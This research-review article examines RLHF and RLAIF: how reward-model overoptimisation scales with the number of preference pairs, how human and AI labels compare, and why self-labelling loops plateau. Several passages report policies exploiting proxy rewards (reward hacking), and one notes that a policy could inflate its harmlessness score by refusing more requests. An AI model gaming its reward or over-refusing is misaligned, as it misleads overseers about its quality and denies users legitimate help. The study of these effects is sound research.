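| 300,000 | 5.16 | 4.17 |

When p is 1, using 500 times as much data, 300,000 pairs instead of 600, raises the limit by only 37%. When p is 0.01, the limit is lower, but the same increase in data raises it by 84%. The limit depends only on the product of p and M, so 60,000 pairs that each have a 1% chance of carrying over to other prompts give the same limit as 600 pairs that always do.

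These figures are upper limits, but Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get fairly close to them. Their method picks about √(2M) answers and compares every pair. With M = 300,000 comparisons, it can fully rank 774 answers. If all of them are relevant, the best is on average about 3.2σ above the mean, compared with the limit of 5.16σ. The achievable gain and the limit both grow with the square root of log M, so within this model a better training method could not avoid the slowdown.

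### Testing the formula

The experiment follows the design of Gao and colleagues on a larger scale. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, supplied the gold rewards. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, sampled 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and split them into 300 pairs per prompt. They increased the data by adding prompts, from 2 prompts (600 pairs) to all 1,000 (300,000 pairs), and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

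To test the proxies, the researchers sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They used each proxy to pick the best of N answers and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any N. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks.

The fit is strong evidence against faster growth, at least for this setup. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, while √M explained 80% and M itself explained 57%. The evidence for the square root of log M over plain log M is much weaker, since plain log M explained 99.0% and the researchers' statistical test could not distinguish between the two. The square root of log M fit significantly better only for the larger proxies. A developer can mostly ignore the distinction, because going from 300,000 pairs to 3 million would add about 30% of the gain made between 600 and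 300,000 if the square root is right, and 37% if plain log M is right.

The results also had the same shape when some labels were wrong. In one version, the researchers drew each label at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 34% of the labels. The curve still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation. The theory gives the same growth rate for random labels of this kind, although it may take more pairs for that rate to appear.

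Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies. They used best-of-N and a calculation that reweights the 8,192 sampled answers as ideal penalised training would, but real training does worse than this ideal. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several methods, on summaries and on safety, with the highest reward possible at each KL divergence. Best-of-N almost reached that limit, although at the high end it needed nearly 10,000 answers per prompt, which is far too many for everyday use. PPO, DPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO) all fell well short. A trained policy would therefore probably gain less from the same labels than Aouad and colleagues' curves suggest.

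### How far to optimise

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with log(pM). A smaller K doesn't make full use of the labels, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many pairs would justify raising K by about 2.3, which in best-of-N means choosing among ten times as many answers.

The rule gives the change in K but not its starting value, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. A value of K that works for one method may also be wrong for another. Gao and colleagues found that both improving the gold reward and overoptimising took far more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-N. A developer would still have to find the right K by testing, and could then use the rule to adjust it as the dataset grows.

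The theorem also explains only why the gain levels off. If the proxy reward were each answer's exact expected reward given the labels, the gold reward would match it on average, and extra optimisation would do no harm. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured comes from real reward models, which don't give this exact expectation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a related model that does produce a fall. In that model, when information about what people want is limited, moderate optimisation can be better than none, but unlimited optimisation is worse than none.

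### Where the assumptions fail

The least realistic assumption is that rewards are independent. If they were, a label on one answer would give no information about any answer outside its pair. The experiment used new prompts and new answers for testing, so a strict reading of the theorem predicts no gain at all. The pairs also shared no answers. With independent rewards, the labels could show only which answer won each pair, and the average winner is just 0.56σ above the mean, however many pairs there are. The growth that Aouad and colleagues measured must therefore come from the reward models generalising from one answer to another, which the independence assumption rules out. The proof therefore does not explain why the formula fits their data well.

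The value of p raises a similar problem. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers gives a K of about 8. If p were 1, the limit from K would make the bound flat after about 1,500 pairs. The theorem can account for growth up to 300,000 pairs only if p is below about 0.005. The researchers did not measure p, and their fitted curves have two free constants, so the experiment tests the shape of the predicted curve but not its size.

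Marklund and colleagues make the same independence assumption in their main result, but suggest relaxing it by grouping similar answers and treating rewards as equal within a group and independent between groups. If M pairs cover at most 2M groups, much the same argument applies to groups as to single answers. The argument would fail if the reward model generalised more strongly. For example, if quality depended only on length, one correct label could show whether longer or shorter answers were better, and the policy could then pick the best of any number of answers. So the limit on the labels' value is not strict for real systems, and a reward model that generalises better could get more from the same pairs.

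The assumption of normally distributed rewards matters less. Aouad and colleagues checked the gold rewards for four test prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. But the proof requires only that very high rewards be no more common than in a normal distribution. Mroueh (2024) had already proved the KL half under that weaker condition in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. If excellent answers were somewhat more common, with a tail that shrinks exponentially, the best of m answers would improve with log m instead of its square root, so returns would still diminish.

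The theorem also assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards. Developers can instead label answers from a policy that earlier labels have improved, as in the online training that Asghari and colleagues tested. Gao and colleagues predicted from their formula that splitting the same amount of training into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add b × d × log k to the gold reward. The second round would add 0.69 times b × d, the third 0.41 times and the fourth 0.29 times.

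Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a gold reward model and 1,000 new pairs per round. Heavy optimisation drove the gold reward below zero after one round, but not after four. This held even when they trained the reward model on only the newest 1,000 pairs, so fresh pairs helped without any increase in quantity. Pooling the pairs from all rounds worked better. Gains became small after about three rounds, roughly in line with the logarithm, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Fresh pairs seem to increase the gold reward, but still with diminishing returns.

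### The gold reward is an AI model too

In all these experiments the "truth" is another AI model, which may be easier to learn from than people are. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating RLHF cheaply, trained and tested policies with three kinds of labels: from people, from a varied pool of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, and from GPT-4 with a single prompt. As optimisation continued, win rates rose and then fell with labels from people and from the pool, but never fell with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, even when the reward model chose among 1,024 answers.

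The GPT-4 labels matched human judgements about as often as another person's did, but they were much more consistent. A new GPT-4 label disagreed with the majority of three others about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for human labels. The developers suspect that human inconsistency makes the reward model worse, which causes overoptimisation to start earlier. Inconsistency cannot be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation with perfectly consistent labels. Still, the difference in consistency suggests that results from a consistent AI labeller may overstate how well human labels would work. Aouad and colleagues leave testing with human labels to future work, and their simulated label noise is only a partial substitute because people also make mistakes that random noise doesn't reproduce.

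The formula describes how well a policy recovers the preferences of whoever supplied the labels, whether a person or an AI. It doesn't measure whether those preferences are good, which is a separate limit. The riddle about holes and water shows the difference. When the small proxy could choose among 30,000 answers, it picked one that described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than "A sponge", so the policy had improved by the experiment's standard.

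## Do AI labels work as well as human labels?

When Google researchers changed only the source of the labels, people liked the resulting policies about equally for summaries and helpful dialogue, and the policy trained on AI labels gave fewer harmful answers. Newer results are more mixed. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of three models scored higher on helpfulness when trained on 10,000 human-labelled pairs than on any amount of AI-made data tested. On summaries, all three models did best with AI-made data. The human and AI datasets contained different prompts and answers, so the labels may explain only part of these differences.

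### The same pairs with two sets of labels

Lee and colleagues used three datasets labelled by people: about 92,000 pairs of summaries from OpenAI, and more than 40,000 pairs each of helpful and harmless dialogue from Anthropic. They then had the largest PaLM 2 model label the same pairs. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then trained a policy against each reward model. All the reward models and policies started from PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model in the same family.

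For summaries and helpful dialogue, people ranked the policies' answers from best to worst. For harmless dialogue, they marked each answer as harmless or harmful instead, because many dialogues had equally safe answers that were difficult to rank.

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels | AI labels, adjusted for length | Human labels, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate over the supervised baseline | 71% | 73% | 59% | 61% |
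| Helpful dialogue: win rate over the supervised baseline | 63% | 64% | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless answers | 88% | 76% | 91% | 78% |

People directly compared the outputs of a policy trained on AI labels with those of one trained on human labels. They preferred the AI-labelled policy's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful answers 52% of the time. After adjusting for length, the figures were 47% and 50%. Neither unadjusted difference was statistically significant. The two policies did differ significantly in harmlessness, and both scored above the supervised baseline's 64%.

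The ties don't rule out a small advantage for either kind of label. The judges assessed about 2,000 sets of answers in total. If these were split evenly among the three tasks, each head-to-head win rate would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The harmlessness result also needs some care, because the harmless rate doesn't measure usefulness. A policy could raise it by refusing more requests. Lee and colleagues also chose the version of each policy that people saw partly by asking a language model to compare each version's answers with the baseline's, which may have slightly favoured the policies trained on AI labels.

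The policies trained on human labels and on AI labels often produced similar summaries, but their mistakes sometimes differed. Summaries from the human-label policy occasionally included plausible details that were not in the post. One gave the writer's age as 20, although the post did not mention an age. Summaries from the AI-label policy sometimes contained run-on sentences or ended with a question that the writer had not asked. When people ranked 70 pairs of summaries without knowing which policy produced them, the rankings showed no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

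Lee and colleagues also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which comes from Reddit. After they adjusted for length, neither human nor AI labels meaningfully improved on the baseline. For that dataset, the choice of pairs seems to have mattered more than the choice of labeller.

### How often people agree with each other

Lee and colleagues found that the AI labeller gave the same label as a person on 78% of the summary pairs where the original annotator had been confident. Two people labelling that dataset agreed 73% to 77% of the time, but they would probably agree more often on those confident pairs. The comparison therefore probably overstates how reliable the AI labeller is relative to a second person.

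AI labeller agreement was lower on the dialogue tasks, at best 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. The helpfulness figure is still higher than the 63% agreement between people that Banerjee and colleagues cite for the Anthropic helpfulness data.

A simple model shows what such figures mean. Suppose that most people would prefer one of the two answers in each pair, and that each person independently picks that answer with probability q. Two people agree if both pick it or neither does, so

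agreement between two people = q² + (1 − q)².

If two people agree 75% of the time, a perfect labeller, which always gives the majority's view, would match a randomly chosen person only about 85% of the time. A labeller as reliable as one person would match 75% of the time. If two people agree 63% of the time, even a perfect labeller would match a person only about 75% of the time, so a labeller that matches 69% of the time has little room for improvement. The limit is lower still if people are nearly unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on others. This comparison is rough because the 63% and 69% come from different samples.

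Agreement also varies a lot with who is labelling and how close the answers are. For *Human or Synthetic?*, two of the researchers each judged 50 comparisons per task between a trained model's answer and a reference answer. They agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of the summaries, whereas in the older datasets agreement was higher on summaries. Their AI judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, agreed with the two researchers on 72% and 76% of the helpfulness comparisons, and on 78% and 66% of the summaries. With only 50 comparisons, each of these figures has a margin of error of more than ten points. They suggest that a small current model disagrees with people about as often as people disagree with each other, but they can't show whether the model or people are more reliable.

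An AI labeller can agree with people often and still be biased. It could match them 75% of the time, for example, and favour the longer answer in most of the pairs where it disagrees with them. Lambert describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI data as the opposite. Agreement rates count random and systematic errors equally, although the two can have very different effects on a policy.

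### Learning curves for the two kinds of label

The first version of the paper by Lee and colleagues, from 2023, also includes results, omitted from the published version, on how the summary reward models improved with more pairs. The reward model trained on AI labels came close to its full-data accuracy after about 5,000 pairs, roughly a twentieth of the dataset, while the one trained on human labels kept improving slightly with more pairs.

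This could mean that AI labels run out of useful information sooner, but that is hard to judge because both reward models were tested on held-out pairs with human labels. A reward model that had learned the AI labeller's preferences perfectly would still be marked wrong wherever the labeller disagreed with people. The early plateau may therefore mean that the reward model quickly reached its labeller's level of agreement with people. A test on held-out AI labels would show whether it was still learning the labeller's preferences.

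The experiment by Asghari and colleagues supports the second reading. In their experiment, the same AI model supplied the labels and judged the policies, and win rates were still rising at 200,000 labels.

The curves cover one task and one small reward model, and Lee and colleagues did not train policies on the smaller sets of labels. The task may matter a great deal because summaries of short Reddit posts are alike in form, so a reward model may need far fewer examples of them than of open-ended conversation. A developer could sensibly check for a plateau after a few thousand AI labels, but 5,000 is not a safe guide to how many labels another project needs.

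### Why less accurate reward models did just as well

Reward models trained on human labels were more accurate than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks. Their pairwise accuracies were 79.3% versus 74.2% on summaries, 76.0% versus 67.8% on helpful dialogue, and 72.1% versus 69.7% on harmless dialogue. However, the policies trained with human and AI labels tied on summaries and helpful dialogue, and the policy trained with AI labels did better on harmless dialogue.

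Part of the gap arises because the human training labels and the test labels came from the same source, as Lee and colleagues point out. A reward model trained on those labels can learn the particular preferences of that group of annotators, such as how much they value brevity. That raises its accuracy on their other labels, but may not improve the final policy's ratings, which come from different people.

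The test pairs also differ from the answers the reward model has to rank during training. Other models wrote the summaries in the OpenAI dataset, while the training answers come from the policy as it changes. A five-point difference in accuracy on the test pairs may be much smaller on the policy's answers.

Consistency may also help AI labels. If inconsistent labels make a reward model easier to exploit, as the AlpacaFarm developers suspected, a reward model trained on human labels could start out more accurate but lose that advantage as training goes on. Lee and colleagues did not test this.

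Finally, a better reward model often improves the policy only slightly, as in the RewardBench 2 results. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, using either one dataset or a mixture of six. They then trained the same 13-billion-parameter policy with each reward model.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Best-of-16 gain over the baseline | Policy's average on 11 benchmarks |
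|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, one dataset | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion parameters, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion parameters, one dataset | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion parameters, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 |

The mixture raised the smaller reward model's RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the policy got slightly worse. The best policy scored only 0.6 points higher than the one trained against the weakest reward model, and most of that difference came from school mathematics. Given these results, it is not surprising that a five-point gap in accuracy made no visible difference to the summaries.

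This also weakens the case that AI labels are as good as human ones. If a policy's performance barely depends on the quality of its reward model, two policies can tie even when one was trained from worse labels. A larger policy than PaLM 2 XS, or one trained for longer, might have shown a difference.

### Labels from a strong model, or answers from it?

A strong AI model can write answers for training as well as compare them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested both uses in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* and found that training a policy on the written answers usually improved it at least as much as training it on the comparisons.

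The study started from a recipe that was common among open models at the time. Developers fine-tuned a model on answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained it on labels from GPT-4, a much stronger model. The labels were the first thing the model learned from GPT-4, so the improvement that looked like a success for AI labels may have come from the switch to a stronger model.

To separate the two effects, Sharma and colleagues trained several base models on the same set of prompts in different ways:

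- In the first version, GPT-3.5 wrote answers to all the prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
- In the second, the model imitated GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's labels for the other 90%.
- In the third, GPT-4 wrote answers to all the prompts, and the model imitated those without any preference training.

Compared with imitating GPT-3.5, training on the labels raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than ten percentage points for almost every base model. But imitating GPT-4 did as well or better for every base model. The pattern was the same when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4. When one strong model supplied both the answers to imitate and the labels, training on the labels added little or nothing to imitation alone.

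It helps explain this result that each pair contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the model in training. GPT-4's labels identified the better of the two but gave no example of an answer better than both. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible answers, in which a teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and a student's around the 40th. Copying the teacher gave a higher average reward than learning from 500,000 pairs of the student's own answers, even though every pair was labelled according to the true reward, because those pairs contained hardly any excellent answers to reinforce.

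Better pairs helped a weak model only slightly, and the base model mattered far more than the source of the answers. Training Llama 7B on pairs built from the stronger Mistral 7B's answers raised Llama's win rate from 45.0% to 47.6%. Mistral 7B reached 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's.

GPT-4 used the same prompt to label the training data and to judge the results, which should have favoured the policies trained on its labels. But GPT-4 may also favour answers written in its own style, which imitation copies directly, so human judges might have seen a smaller advantage for imitation.

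Sharma and colleagues warn that these results do not extend easily to human labels. People find it easier to judge answers than to write them, so a policy can learn things from human comparisons that it does not learn from human-written examples. A strong language model writes good answers easily, so its comparisons add less beyond the answers it writes.

The results also don't overturn the Google comparison, because both of its policies started from the same baseline and a weak baseline would have helped both. They do make the 71% win rate less impressive, since fine-tuning PaLM 2 XS on summaries written by the larger model might have achieved much the same. But a labeller the same size as the policy still produced a 68% win rate over the baseline, so the labels helped even when they didn't come from a much stronger model. And a developer whose policy is already the strongest model it can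 use has no stronger model to imitate.

### Comparing whole datasets

Most developers choose between existing datasets rather than between two sets of labels for the same pairs. Ivison and colleagues compared 14 preference datasets by training Tülu 2 13B on each with DPO. They averaged the scores on tests of factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and following instructions. Before DPO, the model averaged 56.8.

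| Dataset | Labels from | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | AI | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | AI | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | People | 20,465 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | People | 34,269 | 51.5 |

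The five AI-labelled datasets did better on average than the six human-labelled ones (58.3 against 55.9), but two human datasets from Chatbot Arena account for much of the difference. Without those two, the human average rises to 57.3 and the gap shrinks from 2.4 points to 1.0. Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena data cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, which Ivison and colleagues attribute to volunteers who tended to prefer more toxic answers. This drop reflects who volunteered and what they asked for, and trained annotators with written instructions would probably have labelled the pairs differently.

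AlpacaFarm comes closest to comparing labels alone. Models trained on its two datasets differed by only 0.7 points, but the dataset with GPT-4 labels was also twice as large. Neither dataset moved the model's score far from its baseline, so this is weak evidence for any difference between human and AI labels.

The labelling method seems to matter more than whether the labels come from humans or AI. HelpSteer's human annotators scored each answer separately on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and its 9,270 pairs did about as well as HH-RLHF's 158,530. UltraFeedback's AI labels also score qualities separately, and averaging those scores gave 61.0, compared with 60.3 for the AI labeller's single overall score on the same answers.

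The strength of the models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers made little difference. Ivison and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts with answers from only the strongest, middle or weakest group of models, and the average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. They conclude that the choice of winner in each pair matters more than the quality of the answers. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, found that the source of the answers matters greatly. The findings probably differ because DPO learns from the contrast between two answers, while imitation copies one of them.

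The gains also varied by skill. The best datasets raised scores for truthfulness and instruction following by more than eight points, but no dataset changed the score for factual knowledge by more than about one point. Some of the instruction-following tests use an AI judge, which may favour policies trained on AI labels.

### Newer models

Banerjee and colleagues ran the most recent comparison, using three current open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5). Other models produced all the AI data. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts and both answers, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged each pair 32 times, with the answers in varying order. The majority verdict became the label. The researchers trained each model to imitate the preferred answers in its dataset, then trained it on the pairs with DPO. An AI judge compared the trained models'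 answers with reference answers from a human-labelled test set.

The researchers matched human and AI data by cost. A human-labelled pair cost them over a hundred times as much as an AI-labelled one, so their largest human dataset and their smallest AI dataset for helpfulness both held about 10,000 pairs, which also allows a rough comparison at equal size. Llama and Qwen did better with 10,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset from 2025, than with any amount of AI data, up to nearly 100,000 pairs. Olmo did better with the AI data.

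On summaries, training on human labels gave worse results throughout than training on AI labels. Llama's win rate reached 59% with 10,000 human-labelled pairs and 72% with the best-performing amount of AI-labelled data. Qwen won 41% of comparisons before this training, but only 20% after training on 230 human-labelled pairs. It needed about 6,000 pairs to get back to 41%. With 12,000 it reached 53%, well below its best result with AI labels.

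The labels are probably not the main reason the human data did worse on summarization. The human-labelled summaries date from 2020, and much weaker models wrote many of them. Each policy began by imitating the preferred answers, so the one trained on human data learned to write like those older models. A fair test would compare human labels with Qwen's labels on the same old summaries. Lee and colleagues ran essentially that test with PaLM 2, and the two sets of labels tied. The human-labelled helpfulness data, HelpSteer3, is more recent, which may be why it fared better.

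One widely used human dataset did much worse than another for helpfulness, and the gap remained after Banerjee and colleagues removed duplicates and restricted the topics. Averaging over human datasets can therefore hide differences as large as those between human and AI labels.

In a smaller experiment that did hold the pairs fixed, *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) relabelled pairs from HH-RLHF with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. It compared policies trained on the probe's labels with policies trained on the original 50,000 human labels. Human judges preferred the policy trained on the probe's labels when the training method was IPO, a relative of DPO, but preferred the one trained on the human labels when the method was DPO. The paper attributes this to DPO being more sensitive to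 wrong labels. The human evaluation was small, but it suggests that the ranking of two label sources can depend on the training method.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives the strongest recent evidence for human labels, although it tested reward models rather than policies. The researchers added public preference pairs to a starting dataset. The average benchmark score rose by 2.3 points when people had checked the labels, but by only 0.1 points, which could be chance, when only AI models had. The researchers suggest that the limited ability of the AI labellers, which date from 2025 or earlier, may explain the poor result.

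But people did well only with help. In a separate test, annotators who saw just the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. That gain is too small to mean much, because scores for the subsets of pairs used in this test differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone relabelled them. When annotators had notes from a language model on what a good answer needed, the score rose to 72.1. It reached 74.2 when they could use search engines, run code and consult strong language models. The annotators had to make the final decision themselves, but an AI model had contributed to many of their labels.

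## Why can AI feedback reach a performance ceiling?

AI feedback can reach a performance ceiling, where more labels from the same source no longer improve the policy. This may happen because the policy can already predict the labels, or because it keeps learning the AI labeller's mistakes. With correct labels, by contrast, gains that follow the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs get smaller but never quite stop.

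### How much one label can teach

A label with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. It carries less if the learner can guess it. If a reward model expects the first answer to win with probability p, and that probability is accurate, the average information in the label is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A label provides on average 1 bit of information when p is 0.5, 0.81 at 0.75, 0.47 at 0.9, 0.29 at 0.95 and 0.08 at 0.99. A developer would need between three and four labels that the reward model predicts with 95% confidence to get as much information as one label that it predicts with 50% confidence.

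Even these figures are upper limits on what a reward model can learn from a label, because part of the surprise in a label can be noise. Suppose 75% of people prefer the first answer and the reward model already predicts exactly that. A label from a randomly chosen person still carries 0.81 bits, but it gives the reward model nothing to correct.

### What a closed loop cannot add

The extreme case is a model that labels its own answers and trains on the results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, analyse such loops with the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing data cannot increase the information it holds about something else. Let X be what training is meant to teach, such as which answers people prefer. Let P be the model's parameters before a round of training, Q the data that the model generates in that round, and P′ the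 parameters afterwards. I(P; X) stands for the number of bits that P reveals about X. The argument has two steps:

1. The model produces Q from P and some random sampling noise that has nothing to do with X. So I(Q; X) ≤ I(P; X).
2. Training produces P′ from P and Q. Since Q reveals nothing about X beyond what P already did, I(P′; X) ≤ I(P; X).

Suppose two answers are equally likely to be the one most people prefer, and all the information a model has about which one it is amounts to a guess that is right 80% of the time. That guess provides 1 − H(0.8), or about 0.28 bits, of information about the preference, where H is binary entropy. A thousand labels from the same model on the same pair still provide no more than 0.28 bits in total.

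The proof assumes that the model receives no outside information about X while generating data or training. A stronger labeller breaks this assumption because its parameters contain information that the policy's do not. The same argument then limits the policy to the combined information in the two models. Labels from a stronger model can therefore improve a weaker policy a great deal, but the possible gain shrinks as the policy approaches the labeller's ability. Most RLAIF systems also receive some outside information through their prompts, such as the human-written principles in Constitutional AI.

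The inequality limits information rather than performance, and a model may hold information that its answers do not reflect. In mathematics, the answer follows from the question, so a model could in principle work it out without learning any new fact. The model lacks the computation to do so, and the inequality does not account for limits on computation. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, similarly argue that the theorem sets a ceiling, but how much of the available information a learner can use depends on its methods and resources.

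Wang, Li and colleagues also ran six methods in which a model improves largely through data it generates, on mathematics for 15 rounds each. Accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell in all six. In the run they examined most closely, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and ended at 28.9%. A loss of variety fits this fall better than the theorem does. When the model had eight attempts at each problem, the average number of distinct correct solutions fell from 2.6 to 1.4 after the peak. The theorem does not explain the fall because it allows the information to stay constant, and because this run checked answers against known solutions, so the loop was not closed.

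They also propose a warning signal. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's data and measure how much worse it predicts the next round's data. A difference near zero means the new data closely resembles the old. For all six methods, the signal dropped below their threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping when it stayed below the threshold raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%. However, the signal measures only how unfamiliar the data is, so new but nonsensical data would also score well.

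### Why a model can learn from its own judgements

Self-labelling works, at least at first. When Lee and colleagues used a labeller the same size as the policy, the summaries improved almost as much as with their large labeller, and the difference could be due to chance. This was despite the small labeller agreeing with human labels on only 62.7% of confident pairs, compared with 78% for the large one. The test only approximated self-labelling, because the labeller was a general instruction-following model and the policy started from a version fine-tuned on summaries.

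A stricter test in the study used direct RLAIF, which has no reward model. During policy training, the labeller assigns a probability to every score from 1 to 10 for each new answer. The average score, weighted by these probabilities and rescaled to run from −1 to 1, becomes the reward. For helpful dialogue, the labeller and the starting policy were the same model, and people preferred the trained policy's answers to the original's 66% of the time. This figure is not adjusted for length, an adjustment that lowered the other helpfulness win rates in the study by two or three points.

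Direct scoring also beat training through a reward model when both used the same small labeller. Its summaries won 74% of comparisons with the baseline, against 68% for the reward-model method. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model copies the labeller imperfectly and becomes out of date as the policy changes. Part of the apparent ceiling on AI feedback may therefore come from the reward model.

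Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model can improve without new information because training brings out knowledge it already has but cannot easily use, a process they call sharpening. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and finding its most probable complete answer can be extremely hard, even though checking the probability of a given answer is easy.

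Suppose a model starts an answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes", three continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. After "No", only one continuation is possible, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Picking the likeliest word at each step leads to a "Yes" answer, although the "No" answer is twice as likely as any other. If the model samples several complete answers and compares their probabilities, it will usually find the "No" answer, and training can then make it produce that answer directly.

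Huang and colleagues tested this on seven models and six tasks by sampling 50 answers and keeping the one the model gave the highest probability. This often worked better than picking the most likely token at each step. On a set of mathematics problems, correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, as the method requires. Their theory also shows that filtering and imitating a model's own answers works only if the model already gives good answers a reasonable probability, although reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes get around this limit.

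### Measuring the advantage of judging

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's judgement can improve its answers. They sampled 128 answers to each question, asked a model to judge them, and kept the ones it rated well. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are right, and that it approves 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it approves 32 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of the approved answers are right, compared with 40% of all its answers, a gap of 17 points. If it approved right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, however confident its judgements sounded.

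The gap varied greatly with the task and the model. On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model solved 8.8%, and filtering raised this to 25.8%. The three smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing, even though checking a sudoku is much easier than solving one. On trivia questions the gap was below one point at every model size, probably because a model that does not know a fact cannot check it either. When one model judged another's answers, a stronger judge increased the gap and a stronger answering model reduced it. This supports using a strong labeller for a weak policy, and suggests that the benefit will shrink as the policy improves.

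*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) complicates the trivia result. Eight open models trained on invented facts could recognise a fact before they could recall it. More training on the facts usually closed this gap, but training on unrelated material reopened it, because recall faded faster than recognition. Recent models from OpenAI and Google showed a similar pattern on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither recognise nor recall the right answer for the most obscure items, and could recognise but not recall it for somewhat better-known ones.

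The two results are compatible. Davidson and colleagues showed the model the correct answer and asked whether it was right, while Song and colleagues asked the model to judge answers it had written itself. If a model can recognise a fact but never writes it, it has no correct answer of its own to approve, so labelling its own answers would not help. Comparing answers from several different models might help.

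### Where the gains from self-labelling stop

In the example with a gap of 17 points, suppose that the model always gives the same verdict on the same answer. After training on the answers it approved, it writes only answers that it would approve. It then rejects nothing in a second round of judging, and accuracy stays at 57%. The remaining wrong answers are those that the model wrongly approves. If its judging errors were random, it would reject many of these answers in a second round.

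In practice, the loop takes slightly longer to stall. Song and colleagues repeated the process on school mathematics with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. The models became more likely to answer correctly on a single attempt, but less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that the models rejected rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

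Similar limits appear in open-ended conversation. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write answers, score them, and train with DPO on pairs of its best and worst answers. Over three rounds, the model improved at both following instructions and judging answers. Later work ran the method for longer or on other models. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a version with a length control scored 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5% over four rounds on an AI-judged benchmark, so the last round added only 0.6 points. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports a run in which the length-adjusted win rate fell from 26.7% to 24.0%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods did poorly on mathematics.

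However, a model can plateau for reasons other than running out of useful knowledge. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traced one plateau to the way the loop builds its pairs. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too. Over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, the difference in quality between the preferred and rejected answers, as measured by a separate AI judge, shrank to about a ninth of what it had been. When the two answers are nearly alike, most of DPO's adjustment cancels out.

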